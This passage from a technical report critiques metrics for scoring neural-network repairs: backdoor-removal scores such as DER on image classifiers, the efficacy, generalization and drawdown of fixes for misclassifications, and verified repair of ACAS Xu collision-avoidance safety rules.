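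The defense effectiveness rating (DER) gives no credit for gains in accuracy, which can reverse a ranking. On one clean-label attack, Zhu and colleagues started from a network with 84.55% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.93%. The pruning method ANP reduced accuracy to 82.55% and ASR to 0.18%. Their own method, FT-SAM, fine-tunes the network so that its answers stay right even when the weights shift slightly in the worst direction. It raised accuracy to 90.72% and reduced ASR to 3.52%. ANP gets the higher DER, 98.88 against 98.21. If the change in accuracy is instead added to the drop in ASR, in percentage points, FT-SAM scores higher, 102.6 to 97.8, because its accuracy gain of 6.2 points now counts.

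The 6.2-point gain in accuracy is useful to the network's owner but has little to do with the trigger. A clean network of that architecture reaches about 93.7%, so FT-SAM mostly restored ordinary accuracy that the backdoored network lacked. The plain sum lets such gains offset a backdoor that still works. Starting from an ASR of 100%, a method that lowers the ASR to 15% and raises accuracy by 10 points scores 95, the same as a method that lowers the ASR to 5% and leaves accuracy unchanged. A method can easily gain points this way on any network that was badly trained to begin with.

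The units of the plain sum also matter. Sun, Chen and colleagues report relative changes. One of their networks starts with an ASR of 97.25%, and they list a reduction of 99.12%, which is possible only as a proportion of the starting value. The defect part of the score therefore cannot exceed 100, and any total above that includes an accuracy gain. One method, SAU, scored 102.9 on a WaNet backdoor this way. Another, INNER, scored 118.5 on a BadNets backdoor because of a reported accuracy gain of 19.86%. The network started at 86.89%, so that gain would have raised its accuracy to about 104%. The figure is probably missing a minus sign, in which case the score should be 78.8. DER would have ignored the reported gain and so would also have missed the probable loss.

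### A worked example

This example compares four outcomes for a ten-class network that starts with 94% clean accuracy, an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The first is no repair. In the second, the "repair" makes the network assign every image to the same class, which is not the target. In the third, the repair disables the trigger completely, but the network gives most triggered images some other wrong label. The fourth is a good repair.

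| Outcome | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR | Plain sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One constant answer | 10% | 0% | 11% | 0.58 | 0.14 | 16 |
| Trigger disabled, labels lost | 92% | 0% | 40% | 0.99 | 0.69 | 98 |
| Good repair | 92% | 3% | 90% | 0.975 | 0.94 | 95 |

The constant answer is right for one class in ten, so clean accuracy falls by 84 points. No triggered image goes to the target class, so the ASR falls by 100. Robust accuracy is slightly above 10% because the 9,000 triggered images contain nine classes, and the constant answer is right for 1,000 of them. The scores are then

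DER = (1.00 − 0.84 + 1) / 2 = 0.58

RIR = (0.11 − 0.84 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.14

DER rates a useless network that gives the same answer to every input above the network the owner started with. The plain sum has the same fault, because whenever both accuracy and ASR fall, DER equals the plain sum plus one, divided by two. Using relative changes barely helps, since the constant-answer network still scores 10.6 and the untouched network scores zero.

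The defense effectiveness rating (DER) gives equal weight to a point of attack success rate (ASR) and a point of clean accuracy, so it exceeds 0.5 whenever the ASR falls by more points than accuracy does. A strong backdoor starts with an ASR near 100%, and accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so a method that destroys the network almost always scores above 0.5. The score is highest on hard datasets, where the network has less accuracy to lose. For example, a Tiny ImageNet network with 62% accuracy and an ASR of 100% would get a DER of 0.69 if the repair made it assign every image to the same non-target class out of the 200.

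RIR avoids this problem because a ruined network cannot recover labels. It also separates the last two rows, where DER is slightly higher for the repair that loses most of the labels. But RIR ignores which classes the remaining errors fall into, so a repair with 90% robust accuracy scores the same whether the other 10% of images are scattered across classes or all assigned to the attacker's class. Its maximum also depends on how hard the task is. A flawless repair of a CIFAR-10 network with 93.65% accuracy would score about 0.97, but on Tiny ImageNet, where the same architecture reaches 57.81%, it would score only 0.79.

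### Published scores

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to check the formula. The researchers tested nine repair methods, including their own, against six attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, and gave each method clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. Their method computes, for each class, the smallest shift in the signals entering the final layer that would push every clean image into that class. A backdoor's target class needs an unusually small shift. The method then fine-tunes the network to classify images correctly even with that shift added.

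These are the averages over the six attacks for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from the individual results.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER | Highest ASR on any attack | Attacks with ASR of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.73% | 99.71% | – | 100% | 0 of 6 |
| FT-SAM | 92.86% | 2.02% | 98.41 | 4.50% (Blended) | 6 |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 92.24% | 2.43% | 97.90 | 10.88% (BadNets) | 5 |
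| SAU | 89.96% | 1.14% | 97.40 | 1.71% (TrojanNN) | 6 |
| Fine-pruning | 93.48% | 19.57% | 89.95 | 100% (BadNets) | 4 |
| FST | 93.44% | 39.93% | 79.75 | 100% (BadNets) | 2 |
| CLP | 75.73% | 29.33% | 76.23 | 100% (WaNet) | 3 |
| ANP | 89.88% | 49.34% | 73.12 | 100% (TrojanNN) | 3 |
| TSBD | 79.76% | 47.38% | 69.18 | 93.77% (LIRA) | 3 |
| RNP | 93.56% | 62.65% | 68.30 | 99.93% (TrojanNN) | 2 |

Fine-pruning left the ASR of the BadNets backdoor at 100% and lowered accuracy from 93.81% to 93.68%. The formula gives (0 − 0.0013 + 1)/2, or 49.94 on the percentage scale, which is the published figure. A method that does nothing scores about 50, so 49.94 does not mean that fine-pruning was half effective.

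CLP did far worse on WaNet. Accuracy fell from 93.41% to 10.23%, and the ASR rose from 99.59% to 100%. Clipping sets the rise to zero, so the score is (0 − 0.8318 + 1)/2, or 8.41 as a percentage, which again matches the published value. The network got only one class in ten right and put every triggered image in the target class, so it was evidently predicting the target class almost every time. If it had collapsed onto any other class, the ASR would have been zero and the DER about 58.

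Both rows fit Wu and colleagues' definition but not the formula printed in the paper by Iwahana and colleagues, which swaps the two terms and misplaces a bracket. Taken literally, that formula would make fine-pruning's score negative. Recomputing a row or two takes a minute and is worth doing before relying on anyone's composite scores.

Their results also include a network ruined like the one in the worked example. On a larger network, a ResNet-50, ANP cut the ASR of WaNet to zero but also cut clean accuracy from 92.83% to 12.36%. The published DER is 60.48, although the printed accuracies give 59.2. On the same architecture, RNP left a BadNets backdoor fully working and accuracy almost intact, and scored 49.85. Neither network is fit for use, but the second scored lower even though only it can still classify ordinary photographs.

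Abad and colleagues also found such collapses on CIFAR-100, where the methods with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) against the clean-label attack Narcissus achieved that rate by reducing clean accuracy to single digits.

Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ABL entirely removed a backdoor planted with the SIG attack, but the resulting network had 48.06% accuracy, down from 84.49%, and a DER of 80.72. (ABL trains a new network on the poisoned data instead of repairing the old one, but they scored it in the same way.) Plain fine-tuning against TrojanNN had a similar DER of 81.80, with 92.59% accuracy and an ASR of 35.50%. Hardly any owner would consider these two results equally good.

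DER also depends on how well the attack worked initially, because the ASR cannot fall by more than its starting value. For the all-to-all version of BadNets, Zhu and colleagues began with an ASR of 74.42%, so the highest possible DER was 87.21. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 1.03% with almost no loss of accuracy and scored 86.69. Against TrojanNN it left a higher ASR, 4.12%, but scored 97.57. It is reasonable to compare DER between methods on the same backdoored network, but not between attacks unless their starting ASRs are close.

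### Single failures behind an average

Fine-pruning had a DER between 92.89 and 99.66 on five attacks and failed completely on the sixth, but its average DER of 89.95 makes it look fairly effective against all of them. The average ASR of 19.57% is just as misleading, because no attack had an ASR near that figure: four were below 3%, one was 13.96% and one was 100%.

Averages can hide lost accuracy in the same way. CLP's average accuracy of 75.73% covers five networks with between 84% and 91% and one with 10.23%. TSBD's average of 79.76% includes a BadNets network that was left with 29.22% accuracy and a backdoor that still worked on 91.38% of triggered images.

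The highest ASR across the six attacks is more informative than the mean, because the attacker chooses the attack and may well choose one that the usual repairs miss. The mean would be the right summary if the backdoor in the owner's network were drawn at random from the six. Reporting the highest ASR takes only one extra column, but it tends to rise as an evaluator tries more attacks, so it is comparable only between methods tested against the same list.

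A method that removes backdoors on one dataset may fail on another. FT-SAM kept the ASR at or below 4.5% on all six CIFAR-10 backdoors, but Iwahana and colleagues found that on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs, it left BadNets at 100%, Blended at 60.78% and TrojanNN at 43.53%. A failure in one study is not conclusive either. Fine-pruning left BadNets at 100% on CIFAR-10 in one study, but Zhu and colleagues had earlier got an ASR of 0.84% with a closely related network and the same share of clean data.

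### Thresholds and plots

Setting a maximum attack success rate (ASR) avoids having to decide how much clean accuracy a given reduction in ASR is worth. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* takes versions of the repaired network from different stages of fine-tuning or different amounts of pruning, keeps those with an ASR of at most 10%, and picks the one with the highest clean accuracy. If none qualifies, the table entry is "NQ" (not qualified), however high their clean accuracy. Plain fine-tuning and the related method NAD both received NQ against the Input-Aware attack on all three datasets in the main tests.

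The constant-answer network would pass the first step but lose to any working repair in the second. If no other candidate passed, it would win. Requiring a minimum clean accuracy prevents this, and gives the evaluator the two conditions from the start of this report, a largest acceptable violation τ and a largest acceptable loss ε.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* instead lets each repair lower clean accuracy by at most 5% and then compares what remains of the backdoor. For example, it tests a method that clips unusually large weights at a range of clipping levels and reports the strongest one within the limit. This suits an evaluator who is testing how well an attack survives, since it gives the repair its best realistic chance. The first kind of gate, which limits how much of the backdoor may remain, suits an owner who cannot put the network into use until the backdoor is gone.

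Pass/fail thresholds also distort comparisons. A method gets no credit for going below the threshold, and picking the most accurate qualifying version tends to favour the mildest repair that passes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, plain fine-tuning qualified against WaNet on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 9.83%, although about one triggered image in ten was still classified as the target class, many times the rate for a clean network. Tiny differences near the threshold can also determine whether a method passes. The method of Iwahana and colleagues has an ASR of 10.88% on BadNets, so it fails there with a limit of 10% but passes on all six attacks with a limit of 11%.

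Averaging only the runs that qualify can also hide failures. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* does this with three runs of each repair. NAD's ASR of 9.45% for WaNet on CIFAR-100 comes from a single run because the other two did not qualify. The paper gives the number of qualifying runs in a different table, but it should appear next to the average.

The remaining option is to plot clean accuracy against ASR, with one point for each repaired network. Wu and colleagues do this for every pair of attack and defence, with accuracy on the vertical axis, so good repairs appear in the top left corner. Most of their points lie at almost the same height as the unrepaired networks, which shows that most of the defences reduce clean accuracy only slightly. The plot also separates ruined networks, which fall to the bottom, from failed repairs, which stay on the right, even though both might have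 a DER of 55.

A plot also shows when two methods can be compared without weighting accuracy against ASR. In the CIFAR-10 averages above, FT-SAM has higher accuracy and a lower ASR than the method of Iwahana and colleagues, so it is better on any sensible score. Choosing between FT-SAM and SAU does require a weighting, because SAU's ASR is 0.9 points lower but its accuracy is also 2.9 points lower. If a method has an adjustable strength, such as the number of neurons to prune, the evaluator can plot every setting and join the points. The curve shows whether a good result depends on one particular setting, which an owner without triggered images could not find.

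Composite scores are useful when there are hundreds of results, because a plot of that many is hard to read. Wu and colleagues use a grid of DER values, coloured from low to high, to show which of their 192 pairs of attack and defence deserve a closer look. A rough score is good enough for this, provided that the ASR, clean accuracy and robust accuracy behind each cell are also available.

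## Scoring the repair of ordinary misclassifications

Most defective networks misclassify some inputs, such as photographs taken in fog or pictures of cats that they label as dogs, but have no trigger to disable. To score a repair of such errors, the evaluator needs one figure each for the repair set, the held-out defect set and the clean test set.

### Efficacy, generalization and drawdown

Sotoudeh and Thakur use a separate measure for each:

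Efficacy = Acc(f′, repair set)

Generalization = Acc(f′, held-out defect set) − Acc(f, held-out defect set)

Drawdown = Acc(f, clean test set) − Acc(f′, clean test set)

As before, f and f′ are the network before and after the repair, but Acc is now the share of the named set that the network classifies correctly. Generalization and drawdown are differences in percentage points. A negative drawdown means that ordinary accuracy improved.

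Suppose a network classifies 96% of clean handwritten digits correctly but only 20% of foggy ones. A repair method receives 100 foggy digits that the network misclassifies, and the repaired network classifies all 100 correctly. Of 2,000 other foggy digits, the network classified 400 correctly before the repair and 404 after. Of 10,000 clean digits, it classified 9,600 correctly before and 9,590 after. Efficacy is 100%, generalization is 20.2 − 20.0 = 0.2 percentage points, and drawdown is 96.0 − 95.9 = 0.1 percentage points.

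This network has memorized 100 answers and learned almost nothing about fog. This happens easily because 100 images constrain a network very little. For each image, the correct digit must outscore the nine others, which gives 900 inequalities in total. Even the small digit classifier that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired has 88,010 parameters. Many parameter settings satisfy all 900 inequalities, and most of them would not help the network classify other foggy images.

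REASSURE, introduced in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, builds a small patch network for each listed input. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave it 100 foggy digits, and it corrected all of them. Accuracy stayed at 96.29% on clean digits and at 23.20% on 9,000 other foggy digits. They compare the method to a look-up table. It scores perfectly on both efficacy and drawdown, so only the held-out foggy digits show that the defect remains.

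Papers use these names inconsistently. Sohn and colleagues define a repair rate as the share of misclassified inputs that the repair corrects. They measure it on the inputs that their method, Arachne, used, so it is a form of efficacy. *RepTran* measures a repair rate on inputs that the method never received, so it is a form of generalization. Ma and colleagues use "generalization" for the accuracy on the held-out defect set after the repair, without subtracting the accuracy before the repair.

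Sohn and colleagues also report a success rate, but their definition of success is very lenient. They count a run as successful if it corrects at least one of the listed errors and breaks none of the 200 correctly classified inputs that the method also received. When they gave Arachne five unrelated errors from a CIFAR-10 network, 67% of the runs succeeded, but the average run corrected only 18% of the errors.

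### What a proof about listed inputs promises

Several repair methods come with a proof that the repaired network classifies every listed input correctly. For a finite list, the proof adds little, since anyone can check the result by running the repaired network on every input. Fine-tuning until the network classifies them all correctly gives the same assurance. Unlike fine-tuning, which may keep running without success, Sotoudeh and Thakur's solver can also prove that a layer cannot be repaired.

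Their solver also guarantees the smallest possible change to the weights of that layer, but a small change in weights can still change many of the network's answers. When they repaired SqueezeNet on 400 hard photographs, repairing an early layer could lower ordinary accuracy much more than repairing a late one, even though each repair was the smallest possible for its layer.

A proof is more useful when the specification covers infinitely many inputs, because testing cannot check them all. In their experiment on foggy digits, Sotoudeh and Thakur specified lines instead of single images. Each line runs from a clean digit to a foggy copy of it, through every intermediate amount of fog, and the repaired network provably classifies every image on the line correctly. The proof does not extend to any other digit. After repair with 100 such lines, the network still misread 34.5% of the foggy test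 digits.

Correcting the targeted inputs also does not guarantee that the network makes fewer errors overall. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) shows this on tasks small enough to check every legal input. The remedy for one set of models, which sorted short sequences, was to retrain them with more examples of the difficult kind. This is not repair, but the scoring problem is the same. Retraining corrected all five targeted sequences, in which one symbol fills all six places, for every random seed tested. But total failures over all 19,530 legal inputs increased, probably because the repeated difficult examples crowded out other training inputs. On a counting task, the same kind of remedy removed all 42 failures among 335,922 inputs and added none. An evaluator who checked only the targeted inputs would have scored both remedies as complete successes.

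### Results on corrupted digits

The foggy digits are the best-documented early case. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a three-layer network using 10 to 100 lines and compared their solver with fine-tuning at two learning rates. Fine-tuning cannot use a whole line, so they gave it points sampled from the lines. Each table cell shows generalization, then drawdown, in percentage points.

| Lines in the repair set | Solver, layer 2 | Solver, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 |
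|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.7 / 1.3 | 32.1 / 5.7 | 27.5 / 8.3 | 4.2 / 56.0 |
| 25 | 35.5 / 1.8 | 38.3 / 5.5 | 51.0 / 3.8 | 22.4 / 36.5 |
| 50 | 38.3 / 2.6 | 44.5 / 5.9 | 55.8 / 4.7 | −8.2 / 85.2 (never converged) |
| 100 | 42.9 / 2.4 | 46.0 / 5.9 | 60.0 / 3.2 | 37.7 / 31.4 |

They conclude that fine-tuning sometimes generalizes slightly better but with higher drawdown. Their results favor fine-tuning more strongly than that. With 25 lines or more, fine-tuning at the lower rate beat the layer 3 repair on both generalization and drawdown. It also generalized 15 to 18 points better than the layer 2 repair, with at most 2.1 points more drawdown. The solver was better with only 10 lines, and it doesn't require choosing a learning rate. Fine-tuning at the higher rate ruined the network, and an owner would need a validation set to discover this before using the network.

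Ma and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025. Their method, ProRepair, divides the network into an early part that extracts features from the image and a late part that turns the features into a class. For each listed input, it searches for a small box of feature values that the late part is guaranteed to classify correctly. It then adjusts only the early part until the late part classifies the input's features correctly. Ma and colleagues also applied ProRepair to whole regions of inputs, which the next section covers.

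They tested on MNIST-C, a standard collection of 15 sets of altered handwritten digits, with 10,000 images in each set. In each set, they drew the 100 listed errors from 1,000 images and measured generalization on the other 9,000. PRDNN is Sotoudeh and Thakur's solver, and APRNN is a later solver-based method that keeps the network's original structure. The table gives averages over the 15 sets for a six-layer network that started with 96.29% accuracy on clean digits and 75.26% on altered ones. All four methods had 100% efficacy.

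| Method | Accuracy on held-out altered digits | Generalization (points) | Drawdown (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 88.08% | 12.82 | 0.69 | 1.6 s |
| APRNN | 80.25% | 4.99 | 2.85 | 99.8 s |
| PRDNN | 76.71% | 1.45 | 2.53 | 5.1 s |
| REASSURE | 75.39% | 0.13 | 0.00 | 1,921 s |

PRDNN looks respectable in the first column, but it gained less than 1.5 points. On eight of the 15 sets it lowered accuracy on held-out altered digits while correcting all 100 listed ones. The same is true of APRNN. In their text, Ma and colleagues confuse the two ways of counting. Averaging over three digit networks, they report a generalization of 67.2% for PRDNN and nearly 0% for REASSURE, but the first figure is accuracy after repair and the second is a gain. Measured the same way, the two methods are nearly level in the table.

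The average gain also depends on which alterations the evaluator includes. ProRepair raised accuracy on foggy digits from 23.20% to 81.93%, but on digits crossed by a dotted line only from 94.21% to 94.67%. Six of the 15 sets started above 91%, and one of them, "identity", contains unaltered digits. Ma and colleagues attribute the small gains on such sets to the lack of room for improvement. An evaluator can check this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

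Share of the gap closed = generalization / (100% − accuracy before the repair)

ProRepair closed 76% of the gap on fog (58.73/76.80) but 8% on dotted lines (0.46/5.79), so lack of room for improvement can explain only part of its smaller gain on dotted lines.

Both studies tested PRDNN on fog, with very different results. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured a generalization of 42.9 or 46.0 points using 100 lines, while Ma and colleagues measured 6.8 using 100 single images. The repair sets probably explain much of the difference, though the networks also differ and the repaired layers may too. The 100 lines gave the solver 16,024 points where it had to enforce the right answer, including clean digits and every stage of fog in between. A generalization figure therefore depends on both the method and the repair set, and it means little unless the paper describes both.

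### Building the held-out defect set

With ordinary errors, unlike backdoors, the evaluator has to decide which other errors count as the same defect.

The easiest choice is to test on other images with the same corruption, as in the experiments above. This favors the repair method, since a real camera will also record rain and fog of other densities.

Another option is to use errors in which the network confuses the same two classes. Sohn and colleagues define a single fault as one class mistaken for another, and in their CIFAR-10 network the most common was cats classified as dogs. They gave Arachne five of these errors along with 200 correctly classified images. Averaged over 30 runs, the number of cats classified as dogs fell by 27.5% in the training data and 21.3% in the test data, so most of the effect carried over to new images. But the drop came largely from the network predicting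 "cat" more often, so it also misclassified more dogs, which a held-out set containing only cats would not show.

Errors of the same kind were also easier to correct than a random mixture. Arachne corrected 34% to 49% of the five listed errors when they all came from one of the three most common confusions, but 18% when they were unrelated. An evaluator who groups errors by class pair should therefore expect better results than one who samples them at random, even with the same method and network.

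Repairs of class pairs are hard to score because an accurate network makes few errors of any one kind. *RepTran* repairs a vision transformer and tests it on 18 groups of errors from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Some groups contain one class mistaken for another, and others contain all the images that the network wrongly put into a class or wrongly left out of it. The average repair rate on held-out errors was 74.7%, compared with 17.1% for Arachne on the same network. Averages over all 18 groups are informative, and this gap is large enough to trust. Comparisons within one small group are mostly uninformative, because the held-out groups contain only 8 to 42 images each. In a group of eight, one image changes the repair rate by 12.5 points. If a repair corrects six of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 35% to 97%.

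Repair methods score highest when the held-out inputs are close to those in the repair set. If the evaluator of the foggy-digit repair had built the held-out set from half-fogged copies of the digits in the repair set, the solver would have scored 100%, because those copies lie on the lines that it provably repaired. Slightly shifted or brightened copies of photographs in the repair set also tend to raise the score, though they don't guarantee 100%. Such a held-out set usefully measures whether the repair covers small variations of the listed inputs, but not whether it generalizes to new digits or photographs.

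The evaluator can also test a repair on defects it did not target. *ArchRepair* repairs a network for one of 15 corruptions and then tests it on the other 14. It reports that the repairs did no harm there and sometimes helped. For example, repairing a Tiny ImageNet network for fog also raised its accuracy on other corruptions. This is stronger evidence for the method than a gain on more foggy images. However, a method that repairs fog without improving accuracy on snow has not failed, because the repair was only meant for fog. It is best to report results on targeted and untargeted defects separately.

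The scores before and after the repair must come from the same images. *ArchRepair* takes 1,000 errors from the test set for the repair and excludes them from the final test. It reports an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 85.00% for the unrepaired ResNet-18 and 88.29% for the repaired one. The 85.00% also appears in a preliminary experiment that seems to have used the whole test set. If only the 88.29% excludes the 1,000 errors, the repair made the network worse, because excluding them from the unrepaired network's 1,500 errors on 10,000 images would raise its score to 8,500 out of 9,000, or 94.4%. If both figures come from the whole test set, the improvement amounts to 329 images, all of which could be among the 1,000 used for the repair. In either case, the figures do not show that the repair generalized.

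Sometimes no grouping is available, as with the 752 hard photographs that Sotoudeh and Thakur used to repair SqueezeNet. An evaluator could still set aside a random sample of the photographs and test whether repairing the network on the rest improves its accuracy on the sample. Their cautious version of fine-tuning comes close to this, since it held out a quarter of the photographs and stopped when accuracy on them began to fall. The resulting networks never classified more than 28% of the repair set correctly, which suggests that learning some hard photographs did little for the others.

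The loss of accuracy on ordinary images, or drawdown, is easier to measure in such a case, but measuring it requires a large enough test set. The solver's drawdown on SqueezeNet was 3.6 points with 100 hard photographs, 1.1 with 200, 5.1 with 400 and 5.3 with all 752. It would be odd if repairing 200 photographs really did less damage than repairing 100, and the difference is only about a dozen images in a clean test set of about 500. Sotoudeh and Thakur also listed the result for the best layer each time. Fine-tuning lost between 8.2 and 15.4 points, and the difference between its losses and the solver's is harder to attribute to chance.

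Evaluators must also measure drawdown on images that the method did not receive. Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne 20 errors of a fully trained CIFAR-10 network one at a time, keeping each successful repair before starting the next. Arachne repaired 15 of them, and none of those repairs made the network misclassify any of the 200 correct inputs it was meant to preserve, but accuracy on unseen images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%. No single repair lowered accuracy much (the largest drop they describe was 0.64 points), so an owner who patches errors as they arrive should measure the total drop across all repairs.

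### Small and large networks

*NNrepair* (2021) shows that success on a small network can be misleading. The method computes a separate repair for each class with a constraint solver, then combines the repairs. On poisoned MNIST digits, which carry a white square in one corner, it raised accuracy from 10.38% to 55.94%, with a drawdown of 3.11 points. On CIFAR-10 photographs poisoned with the same kind of trigger, its best result was an increase from 15.89% to 19.66%, with a drawdown of 0.61 points. The MNIST result alone would suggest that the method removes about half of the errors on poisoned inputs.

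On ordinary errors, *NNrepair* raised accuracy by only 0.20 percentage points on the weaker digit classifier, 0.02 on the stronger one and 0.16 on CIFAR-10, even though the networks were small. With 10,000 test images, these gains amount to 20, 2 and 16 images. *NNrepair* tried several ways of combining the repairs and reported whichever did best on the test set, so the smallest gain could easily be luck. The paper acknowledges that a user would need a separate validation set to make that choice.

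The stronger classifier gained less, which fits a wider pattern. A poorly trained network can still be improved easily, so almost any sensible adjustment will help. Sohn and colleagues deliberately stopped training early in most of their experiments to obtain enough errors. Some repairs of a single image then slightly raised accuracy on the whole test set, which they attribute to the room for improvement left by the short training. When they used a fully trained network, accuracy fell.

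Solver-based methods also scale poorly to larger networks. On the six-layer digit network, PRDNN's drawdown averaged 2.5 points. Ma and colleagues also used it to repair backdoors in larger networks, giving it 50 triggered images with their correct labels. On a VGG11 network for CIFAR-10, it corrected all 50 images for each of three backdoors, but clean accuracy fell by between 55 and 78 points. One of the repaired networks classified 13.78% of ordinary photographs correctly, little better than guessing. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, PRDNN ran out of memory, needing more than 256 gigabytes.

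The defects differ as well as the networks, so size may not be the whole explanation. Memory limits also meant that Ma and colleagues could let the solver change only part of one layer, and making 50 corrections with so few weights may itself have caused much of the damage. Still, an owner with the same computer would face the same limits. Each of these ruined networks does provably classify its 50 listed images correctly.

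ProRepair worked much better on the larger networks, but its repairs also generalized less well as the task became harder. Repairing the same three backdoors on VGG11 and CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 to 2.7 points, and the repaired networks classified 55% to 87% of held-out triggered images correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, accuracy on triggered images fell to between 29% and 64%, although the repaired networks still classified 68% to 74% of ordinary photographs correctly.

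*ArchRepair* found a similar contrast between datasets, though the reservation about its test images applies to these figures too. It reports gains of 3.3 to 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 for four architectures. On Tiny ImageNet, the three ResNets gained between 0.6 and 2.2 points, but the accuracy of the fourth network, a DenseNet-121, fell from 48.73% to between 45.26% and 47.69% under all seven methods tested. *ArchRepair* suggests that this network was already close to the highest accuracy possible on the dataset, which is doubtful because other networks score far higher on it. Lack of data does not explain the failure either, since the methods had the full training set as well as the 1,000 errors.

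## Scoring the repair of safety, robustness and fairness violations

An owner can also state a defect as a rule about a whole range of inputs. Safety and robustness rules share one form:

for every input x in the region R, the output f(x) meets the condition C

For a collision-avoidance network, the input set R might contain every situation in which the other aircraft is far away. For robustness, R contains every slight alteration of one photograph, and the output condition C requires the correct label. A fairness rule compares outputs, either between groups of people or between two versions of the same person, so no single output can violate it.

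### One safety rule in two versions

The ACAS Xu networks approximate a large table of advisories for unmanned aircraft in a much smaller form. Their five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network outputs a score for five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

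Repair experiments often use property 2, which applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft being advised flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The network issues the advisory with the lowest score. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) requires only that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score. Ma and colleagues print a stricter version, in which it must get the lowest score, so a network that ranks it second satisfies the first version but not this one.

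The wording of the rule affects which networks count as defective. Dong and colleagues found that 34 of the 45 networks broke it. Ma and colleagues repaired 36, including two not on the earlier list, as one would expect under the stricter version.

### Counting violations on sampled inputs

The simplest measure is the violation rate:

VR = (sampled inputs on which the network breaks the rule) / (all sampled inputs)

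Sun, Sun and colleagues used it to evaluate their repair method, CARE. To find the neurons responsible for a defect, CARE holds each neuron's output at fixed values, measures the effect on the unwanted behaviour, and selects the 10% of neurons with the largest effect. It then searches for new weights for those neurons that minimise

(1 − α) × (rate of unwanted behaviour) + α × (1 − accuracy)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of accuracy.

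One study repaired three ACAS Xu networks, each of which violated a different property, and tested each network on 10,000 sampled inputs on which it had violated that property before the repair. The violation rate fell from 100% to 0.65%, 0% and 0.01%. Under the study's definition, a network is "violation-free" if its violation rate is below a chosen threshold, so the first network would qualify at a threshold of 1%, even though 65 of its 10,000 inputs still produced forbidden advice.

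If a repaired network produces no violations on 10,000 random inputs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true violation rate is below about 0.03%, or one input in 3,300. This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

### Proving that no violation remains

A verifier is a program that calculates bounds on a network's outputs for all inputs in a region at once. It starts from the range of each input and calculates the range of each neuron, layer by layer. The resulting bounds are often wider than the true range. Suppose two neurons a and b both equal an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is a − b. The output is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only ranges calculates bounds of −1 and 1. If the rule requires an output above −0.6, these bounds are too wide to prove that the network satisfies it. If the verifier splits the region at x = 0.5 and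 bounds each half separately, the bounds tighten to −0.5 and 0.5, which are enough to prove that the network satisfies the rule.

A verifier can return a proof that the network follows the rule, an input that breaks it, or "unknown". Evaluators should report unknown results separately, because they are not evidence of a violation.

NREPAIR, the method of Dong and colleagues (unrelated to *NNrepair*), was an early attempt to repair whole regions. It splits a region into parts and, in each part where the verifier cannot prove the rule, adjusts the outputs of a few neurons until the proof succeeds. This produces a collection of modified networks, each used only for inputs in its own part of the region.

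Dong and colleagues gave NREPAIR 36 tasks: the 34 violations of property 2 and one each of properties 7 and 8. It repaired 98.46% of the parts on average. But a property holds for a network only if it holds in every part, so NREPAIR fully succeeded on 32 of the 36 tasks, or 89%. In each of the other four, one or two parts remained unrepaired. They suggest that the system could raise an alarm whenever an input falls in an unrepaired part.

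ProRepair returns a single network. It estimates which input in the region breaks the rule most severely, corrects the network on that input, and runs the verifier. If the proof fails, it splits the region along the input variable that seems to matter most and repeats. It repaired all 36 networks, in 0.9 to 21 seconds each. APRNN, the best earlier method that Ma and colleagues tested, repaired eight. APRNN can only handle a part of the region if the same neurons are active throughout that part, so they had to split the region into more than 500 parts before running it.

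The result of 36 out of 36 is not directly comparable with NREPAIR's 32 out of 36, because the tasks and the wording of property 2 differ.

### Measuring kept performance without a test set

The training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public, so researchers cannot measure its accuracy in the usual way. Dong and colleagues measure fidelity instead:

Fidelity = (test inputs on which f and f′ give the same answer) / (all test inputs)

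For each task, they generated 10,000 inputs within the rule's region, excluding those on which the original network broke the rule. Fidelity averaged 97.51% and ranged from 91.67% to 99.97%.

"Accuracy" on ACAS Xu therefore means agreement with the original network. If the original network gave poor advice that did not break the rule, a repair that improves that advice lowers this accuracy score. Anyone with access to the original table of advisories could use it as a better standard.

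NREPAIR passes every input outside the rule's region to the original network, so its outputs there always match the original's. ProRepair changes the one network that handles all inputs, so agreement outside the region matters more. But for ACAS Xu, Ma and colleagues report only success, running time and the number of parts, because the data are not public. They could have generated inputs, as the earlier study did.

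Sun, Sun and colleagues tested CARE on 10,000 inputs per network that the original had handled correctly, and found no violations. However, they checked only whether the repaired network broke the rule, not whether it still gave the same advice. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would never tell an aircraft to turn, yet it would pass this test for property 2 and count as a success in ProRepair's evaluation. Nothing suggests that either method produced such a network, and ProRepair's repairs of image classifiers reduced accuracy only slightly, but measuring fidelity would have settled the question.

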